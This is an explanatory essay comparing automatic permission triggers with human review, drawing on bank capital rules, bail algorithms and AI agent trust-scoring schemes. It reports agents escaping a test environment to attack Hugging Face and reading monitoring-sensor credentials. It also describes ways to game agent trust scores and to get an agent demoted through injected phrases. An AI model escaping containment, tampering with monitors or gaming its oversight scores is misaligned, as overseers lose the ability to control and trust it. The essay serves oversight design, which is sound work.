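The size of a spiral depends on how strongly each round leads to the next. If every dollar of collateral leads to r dollars of further demands, an initial demand of $1 billion grows to a total of $1 billion / (1 − r), which is $2 billion when r is 0.5 and $5 billion when r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the demands continue until the company runs out of assets or somebody intervenes.

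The same thing happens to an AI agent when a refused request lowers its score, as in AgentCap. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) adds up risk points for each request, so a high score is bad. For an agent with the standard level of autonomy, the software approves requests that score 39 or less, escalates those that score 40 to 69, and refuses those that score 70 or more. In its example values, a payment starts at 35 points, a network address outside the company adds 20, and a request outside working hours adds 15. A legitimate payment from a home office at night would therefore score 70 and be refused.

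An agent that retries after a refusal worsens its later scores, because they depend partly on its rate of refusals. After three refusals in ten minutes, the software blocks all further requests for a period, whatever their score. This includes requests to read a file, which start at zero points.

Refusals can be useful evidence, since a hijacked agent may try one forbidden tool after another. A refusal provides some new information about the agent's conduct if the software would have refused the same request from an agent with a perfect record. If the software refused only because the agent's score was already poor, counting the refusal penalises the agent twice for the same event.

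### What a restricted party cannot show

Restrictions also remove evidence. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 agents, a detector flagged about 110, of which roughly 10 were compromised. If all 110 lose write access, none of them will cause a harmful write. The company would see the same result if every flagged agent were compromised, or if none were, so it would be wrong to conclude from the lack of harmful writes that the trigger works.

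Misses are easier to see than false alarms. When an agent passes the check and then destroys a database, the miss is obvious. If the operator tightens the threshold after each visible miss and never hears about false alarms, restrictions tend to grow. Complaints from owners help a little to reveal false alarms, but the owner of a dangerous agent can complain too.

Restricted agents may also lose the means to raise their scores. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that stores information for several AI agents. Each agent starts with a trust score of 1, and the software blocks it from writing or deleting when the score falls below 0.3. An agent can gain trust through consistent writes, accurate retrieval or a low error rate, but a blocked agent can no longer use the first of these.

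The other two can restore its access without showing anything about its writes. The basic change is −0.03 for flagged content and +0.02 for a low error rate, and the software divides each change by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of signals so far. An agent's score would fall below 0.3 after 27 pieces of flagged content in a row. One or two signals of a low error rate would then bring it back above 0.3.

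An operator can still learn something while the restriction lasts, for example by letting the agent propose writes that nobody carries out. But these proposals do not show how the agent would respond to the results of its actions. If the operator has never let an agent with such a low score write, it has no direct evidence of how often such agents would cause harm.

### Locking someone else out

An outsider may be able to cause the suspicious events that a trigger responds to. Many websites lock an account after several failed passwords. Suppose the limit is five attempts and the lock lasts 15 minutes. Someone who knows only the owner's username can keep the account locked with five wrong passwords every 15 minutes, or 480 a day. A simple program can do this for thousands of accounts.

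The lock still protects accounts. At 480 guesses a day, trying every six-digit code would take more than five years, while a site without a limit might allow a program to try them all in an afternoon. The designer has to weigh the harm of a stolen account against the harm of locking out its owner. In a hospital's prescription system, an attacker who locks out every doctor could do more damage than one who gets into a single account.

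AI agents face a similar risk because they process text from strangers. AWS's design immediately demotes an agent if the input to a tool call contains a known prompt-injection phrase. If a support agent copies a customer's message into a tool call, a competitor could get the agent demoted by putting such a phrase in the message, even if the agent ignores it. Obeying a malicious message is much stronger evidence that an agent is unsafe than receiving one. Still, an agent under attack may need protection, and the operator cannot always tell at once whether the attack has worked.

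Shared penalties give outsiders another way to get an agent revoked. In the example from Microsoft's toolkit, an agent loses 7.5 points when another agent that it has worked with commits a violation. If a new agent's score did not recover in between, 27 such violations would be enough for the software to revoke it. An attacker who can easily create disposable agents might find it worthwhile to have them work with the target and then commit violations.

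The motive can also be financial. In the example of the bank with $900 million, conversion would give bondholders shares worth $450 million in place of $200 million in bonds. They would have a strong reason to sell shares in the hope of pushing the price below $6.

### When feedback is the purpose

People often introduce triggers to change behaviour. If a builder fixes an agent to avoid losing write access, the agent's score rises because the rule has worked. In a medical example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), doctors predict who is likely to become ill so that they can prevent the illness, and successful treatment makes the prediction wrong.

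This objection is correct, so a feedback loop is not a defect in itself. The operator needs to know whether the action has changed the target property or only the score and the opportunities for harm. Suppose a company's agents caused 100 incidents a month before it introduced a trigger and 60 afterwards. The number of writes helps to explain the fall:

| | Writes | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 writes |
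|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trigger | 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Afterwards, if agents became more careful | 100,000 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Afterwards, if the company only allowed fewer writes | 60,000 | 60 | 1.0 |

If the company allowed fewer writes, it prevented 40 incidents by giving up 40,000 writes, which may be worthwhile. But the remaining writes are no safer, and incidents will return if the company restores the lost permissions. Even a lower rate per write does not prove deterrence, because the trigger may have removed the worst agents without changing the others. To distinguish deterrence from removal, the company can compare the same agents before and after it introduced the trigger, using similar tasks and a count of incidents that does not come from the score.

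The company can also apply the restriction to a few agents that it already has good reason to consider safe. If their scores fall, the restriction is probably lowering them, as when refused payments reduce an agent's trust score. If agents with known faults score higher under the same restriction but fail as soon as they regain their permissions, the restriction raised their scores without correcting their faults.

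## Automatic trigger or human decision

A person who reviewed each case before permissions changed could catch some of these failures. For example, a reviewer might notice that an agent's score fell only because the software kept rejecting legitimate payments. But review helps only if the person's decisions are better than the trigger's and come soon enough to prevent harm.

### The case for acting automatically

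An automatic trigger can act within a second at any hour, and it treats parties with the same record alike, whichever manager is on duty. It also commits an organisation to act even when waiting is tempting.

Suppose a bank has assets of $90 million and owes its depositors $100 million. If the regulator closes it today, the deposit insurer loses $10 million. The owners would rather keep it open and make a loan with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. If the loan pays off, they keep $10 million. If it fails, the insurer loses $40 million, but the owners are no worse off because their shares were already worthless. Waiting doubles the insurer's expected loss to $20 million. The regulator may still prefer to wait, because closing the bank today is embarrassing and the loan might make the bank solvent again.

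Bankers call this leniency forbearance. American regulators faced criticism for it after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when large numbers of mortgage lenders failed. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. At about half the banks, supervision neither raised capital nor corrected the causes of the problem. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks.

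GAO concluded that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, although regulators may have saved those powers for cases where they expected success. GAO recommended "tripwires" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices.

### Prompt Corrective Action

Later in 1991, Congress enacted a set of tripwires called Prompt Corrective Action, but based them mainly on capital. A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners after it paid its debts. It measures the bank's condition rather than its conduct, so it is not quite a behaviour score, but restrictions follow from it in much the same way. The thresholds below were in force when GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) was published. The first two ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and Tier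 1 is the most reliable kind of capital, mostly shareholders' equity.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Capital as a share of unweighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
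| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

One low ratio is enough to put a bank in a lower category, so a strong ratio cannot offset a weak one as it can in a weighted average. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, each at a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 had recovered.

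A main purpose of the law was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 per cent for the 25 that failed without triggering it. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

These comparisons cover only banks that failed, so they leave out any bank that stayed healthy because of the rule. Officials at the deposit insurer told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. GAO's figures do not show how many failures this prevented.

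A bigger weakness was that capital falls late, because a bank may not record a loss until months after borrowers stop repaying. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0 per cent at healthy ones, and most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. By the time a bank became undercapitalised, it was often too late, and nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters in that condition. In 40 per cent of the 270 cases, the first action under the rule came only when the bank was significantly or critically undercapitalised.

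Regulators had better information than the trigger used but often did not act on it, so relying on their judgment instead might not have worked better. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 per cent had faced no other enforcement action until their last 90 days.

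Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures the year before they failed in 2023, according to GAO. GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review of the two failures, found that supervisors downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action in August. They had not finished it when the bank failed the following March.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) estimates that the two bank failures could cost $22.5 billion. GAO asks Congress to add triggers based on other warning signs, such as poor management or too many assets of one kind. In 2011 it had recommended that regulators consider such triggers, but they did not add them, and Congress had not acted by February 2026. GAO would therefore fix a late trigger by adding an earlier one rather than by giving regulators more discretion, but an earlier trigger leads to more intervention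 in healthy banks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Speed matters even more with AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates their first known action to 9 July. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than two a minute on average, too many for one person to review carefully.

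Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were responsible. A trigger that cut an agent's network access after a burst of failed attempts might have acted within minutes.

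An automatic trigger can act quickly only after someone has decided which signals should count. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents in the incident were being tested on their hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. Failed break-ins are normal in such a test, so a threshold low enough to catch the real attack might have stopped the test repeatedly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also points to a delay unrelated to reaction speed, because the earlier signs had not led anyone to prevent the attack.

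The agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors. If an agent can use such credentials to change what a monitor records, an automatic trigger will act quickly on false information.

### What a person can add

A person can use facts that the score leaves out. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. The formula may be very accurate, but anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction. Similarly, an engineer may know that an agent's repeated failures came from a supplier's outage.

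A party can also argue its case to a person. The people whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud needed someone to look at their pay slips. American banking law requires regulators to give a bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing before they use their judgment to move it to a lower capital category because of unsafe practices.

Finally, a person who decides a case can answer for that decision. Whoever set a trigger's threshold is also partly responsible, but that person chose a rule for scores in general and never saw the case.

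### Formulas and human judgment

In 1954 Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with simple formulas, and found that the formulas generally did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. People sometimes have good reason to override a formula because they know a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg, but they tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur.

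Bail is a close parallel to a permission threshold, because a judge can make a mistake by jailing a safe defendant or by releasing a dangerous one. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used more than 750,000 cases from New York City to build and test an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. The evidence was incomplete, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court.

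Their solution used the differences in strictness between judges with similar cases. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. They then simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. For the same number of extra people jailed, the algorithm reduced crime (including missed court dates) by 75.8 per cent more than the stricter judges did. It could match the judges' reduction by jailing only 48.2 per cent as many extra people.

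The algorithm did better because the stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also released 48.5 per cent of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear and 62.7 per cent were arrested again.

This is strong evidence that a formula can rank risks better than experienced judges, but weaker evidence for an automatic trigger, because the algorithm decided no real cases and defendants had no reason to game it. Judges may also have cared about things the algorithm did not predict, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's children.

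The advantage of formulas also depends on the data and on how soon people get feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. People and algorithms did about equally well in a repeat of an earlier experiment, but algorithms did better on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people did not learn straight away whether each prediction was right. A manager who approves an agent's promotion usually lacks such immediate feedback, since any harm may come months later.

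*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* notes that algorithms do not always beat people when uncertainty is deep, as it often is with new AI agents. The bail algorithm learned from a huge number of past cases with known outcomes, whereas AWS's suggested weights come with no field results. The bail algorithm's success is therefore little reason to trust an untested behaviour score.

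### When people see a score

An advisory score should combine a formula's consistency with a person's knowledge of the case, but people may use it badly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a program that helped pathologists distinguish types of liver cancer. Their accuracy improved when the program was right and fell when it was wrong. Some evidently followed its wrong advice and made errors they would have avoided alone.

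People can also use the same score differently for different parties. In another study that the checklist describes, judges read about invented defendants, and some also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending. For affluent defendants, the estimate lowered the probability of a prison sentence from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent. For relatively poor ones, it raised the probability from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. Checking the score alone would not have revealed this bias, because it arose from how the judges used the score.

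People who approve AI agents' actions one by one also have to deal with a large number of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Allowing either the tester or the classifier to stop a command would have caught 943, six more than the classifier alone.

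Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

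Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects to protect. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. The classifier did much worse in an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Running with an older model, it missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81 per cent) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20 per cent), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Automatic review seems to work much better on obvious dangers than on actions whose safety depends on what the user meant.

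People also do better in some conditions than in others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The reported figures imply that people who judged every action let through about 40 per cent of those seven, while an automatic reviewer let through about 46 per cent. People therefore did at least as well as the automatic reviewer when they had only 18 prompts to answer.

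A third group wrote standing rules in advance and let through about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions. For each kind of action, such as spending money, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when the agent asked. They could have decided in advance, as people do when they set an automatic trigger, but they mostly postponed the decision and then approved the action.

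Approving a promotion is different from approving hundreds of commands. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may look more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

Operators who approve actions because they are tired can also inflate a behaviour score like AWS's, which counts rejections against the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Attackers could also exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

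### When producing a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide whether a score can itself be a decision when a person formally acts on it. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that it merely supplied information, while the bank made the decision.

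The European Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The European court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not be able to.

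Automated decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", so a bank that departs from the score in one case out of ten cannot be sure whether it meets that test. Having a person sign each decision does not settle the question, as with the manager who approves every promotion.

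A second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), dealt with explanations of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. People can use such an explanation to correct mistakes, but they can also use it to game the score.

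In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The existing rules protect people, not AI agents or companies. They could apply to an employee who loses access to work systems because of a risk score, if the effect on them is serious enough.

### Where to put the threshold

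Whoever decides, the right threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a party will cause harm if it keeps a permission. A false alarm costs C_false, and a miss costs C_miss. The expected costs are

restrict: (1 − p) × C_false

leave alone: p × C_miss

Restricting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which means

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

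If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, an operator should restrict any party with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe. That includes a party that is 99.8 per cent likely to be safe. The rule can be right even if most restricted parties are safe, provided that the ratio is accurate and restriction prevents the harm.

The threshold therefore varies with the permission:

| Permission | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Restrict above |
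|---|---|---|---|
| Read public documents | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| Issue refunds | $50 | $950 | 5% |
| Delete accounts | $50 | $49,950 | 0.1% |

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing harm with each permission should keep the first two and lose the third. If the operator used a threshold of 0.1 per cent for all three, it would also block the agent from reading public documents, at an expected cost of $49.50 to avoid an expected loss of 50 cents. If it used 5 per cent for all three, the agent could delete accounts, and the expected loss would be about $500. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when a tier bundles several permissions.

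The formula can also be used to check whether people decide consistently. The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 bail decisions in New York City and found that at least 32 per cent of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, Courthouse News reports. A different threshold, set because they weighed the harms differently, does not fully explain those judges' decisions.

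The formula requires a probability, but most behaviour scores are not probabilities. A trust score of 76 out of 100 does not mean a 24 per cent chance of harm. A score is a calibrated probability if, for example, about 2 per cent of the parties it rates at 2 per cent risk go on to cause harm. Among agents that score 76, 1 in 2,000 might cause harm with a permission at one company and 1 in 50 at another. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent, the first company should let these agents keep the permission and the second should not, even though their scores are the same.

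An operator can convert scores into probabilities by recording how often parties at each score cause harm with a given permission. For dangerous permissions, however, the acceptable risk is so low that few companies have enough data to confirm it. Confirming that agents with a score of 76 pose a risk below 0.1 per cent, for example, would take about 3,000 such agents without an incident. The minimum score for permission to delete accounts is therefore partly a guess, however precise the scores are.

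### When a reviewer is worth the cost

An operator can also order a review before deciding. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 per cent, the costs of the two errors are 1 and 999 as before, and a review costs 0.5. For simplicity, assume reviewers never restrict a safe agent.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the permission in place | 9.99 |
| Restrict automatically | 0.99 |
| Ask a reviewer who is always right | 0.50 |
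| Ask a reviewer who catches 89% of unsafe agents | 1.60 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% of unsafe agents | 9.13 |

A perfect reviewer is the best option, but one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers is hardly better than doing nothing. A reviewer would have to catch more than 95 per cent of unsafe agents to beat the automatic restriction in this example. If the loss from a miss were only 9 instead of 999, the expected loss from leaving the permission in place would be 0.09, and neither a review nor a restriction would be worthwhile.

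### Automatic demotion and reviewed promotion

A common compromise is to demote automatically but have a person approve each promotion. Sato takes this approach in part, so an automatic reduction also revokes authority the agent has passed on to others. The compromise makes sense when delaying a demotion is dangerous but delaying a promotion is only inconvenient. An agent that may be leaking data can do more damage every minute, while a safe agent can usually wait a day for write access.

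Promoting an agent requires predicting how it will handle its next work, and the score is a poor guide to this because the agent's record may contain nothing similar. A human reviewer can ask what the record covers and require a trial. Promotions are also rarer than individual actions, so reviewers are less likely to become fatigued. But the reviewer should not benefit from the outcome. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the reviewer from the beneficiary, because someone who benefits from approving an agent's output has a reason not to intervene.

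Demoting an agent can be risky. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave the records unusable. In such cases C_false is large, so the operator should set a higher threshold or find a restriction that lets the agent finish safely.

The compromise can also keep safe agents restricted. Suppose false alarms cause about 100 of 10,000 safe agents, or 1 per cent, to lose permissions each month. If each waits two weeks for a review, about 50 are restricted at any time. If the reviewers can handle only 60 cases a month, the backlog grows by about 40 a month and reaches about 480 after a year. The reviewers can clear it by spending less time on each case, but they may then approve promotions as automatically as Anthropic's users approve commands.

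The operator decides how many reviewers to hire, but the restricted party often bears most of the cost of waiting for a review. Suppose a wrongful restriction costs the agent's owner $990 and the operator $10, while failing to restrict an agent that causes harm costs the operator $99,000. Counting both parties' losses, the operator should restrict agents with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. If it counts only its own losses, the threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent. It would also have little reason to pay $50 for a review that ends a restriction early. Compensating owners for wrongful restrictions would bring the operator's threshold closer to 1 per cent, but somebody would have to establish which restrictions were wrongful, and a restricted agent has little chance to show that it was safe.

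## Safeguards and what each one costs

Operators can limit most of these failures and still keep automatic triggers. But each safeguard has a drawback, and some give attackers a new way to exploit the system.

### Separate trust for each skill

With a single score, an agent can earn permission for one kind of work by doing well at another. An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate record for each skill. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, give each of an agent's skills one of four levels. At "shadow" the agent drafts actions that are not carried out. At "assist" a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and at "full" it acts freely and is audited afterwards. A sales agent could then pick out promising customers without supervision while only drafting contract terms. Software may lower a level after a severe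 failure, but only a person may raise one. Larsen and Moghaddam have not tested the design, and they don't specify how results other than severe failures should change a level.

Keeping a separate record for each skill leaves less evidence about each one. It takes about 3,000 actions without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, so an agent with ten skills needs about 30,000 to show this for every skill. If it has only 3,000 such actions, spread evenly over the ten skills, the 300 for each skill are enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

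One remedy is to borrow evidence from related skills. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a formula of this kind:

estimate = (n × s + β × m × r) / (n + β × m)

Here n is the number of attempts at the skill being estimated and s is their success rate. m and r are the same figures for a related skill, and β sets how much each attempt at the related skill counts. Suppose an agent has succeeded at 60 per cent of 5 phone tasks and 90 per cent of 50 note-taking tasks. If β is 0.1, the 50 note-taking tasks count as 5, and the estimate for phone tasks is 75 per cent.

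An attacker can exploit this by never attempting a phone task. Then n is zero, β × m cancels out, and the estimate equals r. A single perfect note-taking task therefore gives the attacker a perfect estimate for phone tasks, however small β is. Xia and Wang simulated the attack with published results from 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Under the formula, the attacker got the phone tasks, and the gap in ability between the chosen agent and the best one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation assigned tasks, not permissions, but a permission threshold based on the same estimate would have the same weakness.

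Limiting how many note-taking tasks count does not help, because one is enough to win the phone work. Refusing to use evidence from other skills for an agent that had never attempted the skill in question did work. An attacker can get around this by failing one phone task on purpose, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win the phone work. After two failures, 64 were not enough. By the formula, though, 128 would give the same estimate as 64 did after one failure, so the defence makes the attack take more tasks but does not prevent it.

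In these data, choosing the best agent for each skill instead of the best agent overall raised the average score only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.784, and by just 0.01 on a harder set of tasks. Some of that gain may be luck, because the agents were chosen and scored using the same results. For permissions, a better reason to treat skills separately is that mistakes in some can do far more harm than mistakes in others.

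### A ceiling that no score can raise

A high score can also unlock more than the operator ever meant to risk. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a ceiling that the user sets when granting authority:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. If an agent's record supports refunds and account deletion but the ceiling contains only refunds, the agent may only issue refunds. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

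The grant also lists the kinds of change after which it remains in force, and any other change suspends it. Suspension can matter even when the agent stays the same. If a coding agent moves from testing a program to releasing it, the same mistake can do more damage, so the user may want to decide again whether to grant the permission.

Zhang and Zhang prove that, if four conditions hold, an agent can never cause effects outside the ceilings its users have set. A monitor must check every relevant action and never underestimate what an action will do. Agents must not pass on more authority than they have, and they must be unable to tamper with the monitor. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from these conditions, which real software may not meet.

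The proposal includes no measurements. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a high ceiling gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work. Frequent suspensions would also produce frequent approval requests, which users may stop reading.

A limit on each action is not enough, because an agent that may refund up to $100 at a time can do so a thousand times. The formal version of the proposal therefore allows a budget for the number of actions. A limit on the total also reduces the temptation to misuse a good reputation, as in the earlier example, where a $4,000 weekly ceiling kept an agent's owner honest.

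### Gentler and better-timed responses

A warning stage keeps safe parties from losing permissions over brief faults. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, a trusted tool that scores below 70 is first monitored more closely. By default, the software suspends its write access only if the score is below 50 and the tool has spent 24 hours under monitoring. Complete revocation takes at least another four hours. If the score recovers in time, the tool keeps all its permissions. But a tool that an attacker has taken over also keeps its write access for a day, long enough for 2,400 writes at 100 an hour.

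Waiting for a second reading before acting can be quicker. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe agents at each check, and the operator acts only after two flags in a row. If the errors are independent, a safe agent's chance of losing permissions during 30 checks falls from 26 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. A detector that catches 99 per cent of compromised agents at each check would still catch 98 per cent of them twice in a row. The improvement is much smaller if one odd task causes both false alarms.

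Narayanan and Nagaraj use two thresholds because reviewing an agent and taking it offline are different decisions with different consequences. A drift score just above the first threshold leads to a human review, and a score more than 1.5 times that threshold leads to quarantine. This suits ambiguous signals, but the operator should not wait for a review if an agent has just sent customer records to an unknown address. For cases in between, the agent could keep reading data while a person approves any action it cannot undo.

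**Small steps.** Dividing a permission into steps reduces the reward for gaming any one threshold. In the earlier example, access is worth $10,000, faking a point costs $2,000, and there are ten agents at each score. With one threshold at 70, fifty agents add 150 points between them, and each gets $10,000 worth of unearned access. If the operator instead releases the same access in five steps worth $2,000 each, at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, only agents one point below a step find it worthwhile to fake points. Fifty agents still do so, but they add only 50 points in total, and each gains $2,000 worth of access.

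Some permissions cannot be divided into steps, because an agent either can delete an account or cannot. Steps also delay full access for a safe agent with a score of 70, and each extra threshold is another place where random variation can change an agent's permissions.

TRAP's **rate trigger**, which demotes agents only after a sharp fall, missed slow declines. An operator could add a **level trigger** that acts after three readings in a row below the bottom of the agent's current level, and moves the agent to the level its readiness now supports. In the earlier example, an agent at level 3, which starts at 0.50, declined from 0.52 to 0.22 in five equal steps. The first three steps gave readings of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.34, so the level trigger would move the agent to level 1 at the third reading, four readings sooner than the symmetric rule. A sharp fall would still cause an immediate demotion.

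This calculation covers only one invented history, so the combined rule still needs a proper test. The rule will also produce more false alarms than either trigger alone. If each trigger wrongly demotes 1 per cent of safe agents a month, and their errors are independent, the two together will wrongly demote about 2 per cent.

**One penalty for one cause.** A single fault can lower several parts of a score at once. In an example from *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, a faulty update makes a tool recommend bad settings for a mobile network. The software deducts 18 points because the settings depart from the approved ones, 10 because the network performs worse, and 3 for an anomaly. The tool ends at 69, just below the threshold of 70. Under another rule in the same scheme, when several penalties follow from one action on the same equipment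 within 60 seconds, only the largest counts. If that rule applied to the first two deductions, the tool would keep 79 points and its trusted status.

The drawback is that the score no longer distinguishes a bad setting that harmed the network from one that did not. An attacker might also combine several violations in one action and be penalised for only the worst. A safer use of the same principle is to ignore refusals caused only by a party's already low score. That would stop the spiral in which AgentCap isolates an agent for trying to make ordinary payments.

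### Better evidence

Planted test cases let an operator check an agent's work against known right answers. AWS checks which tools the agent called and in what order, because the wording of a correct answer can vary. An agent that finds a better way to do the task may therefore fail. An agent can also learn to recognise planted cases and behave well only on those. Evidence from planted cases builds up slowly too. If 1 task in 100 is planted, an agent must complete 30,000 tasks before it has done the 300 planted ones needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent.

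Random audits of real work can find problems that nobody thought to test for. If an auditor reads a random 5 per cent of an agent's actions, and 20 of those actions were harmful, the auditor has a 64 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 20. For a single harmful action, the chance is only 5 per cent. Audits therefore work much better against repeated misconduct than against one large theft. The sample needs to be random because an auditor who reads only the logs of low-scoring agents will never discover that a high score can hide harm.

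**Independent records.** Both methods depend on accurate records. In the audit log in Microsoft's tutorial, each entry contains a fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. But this chain protects an entry only after the software has written it, so if an ambulance trust had entered a false response time in such a log, the log would have preserved it. A record from someone with nothing to gain, such as a bank's own list of the refunds an agent sent, is better evidence.

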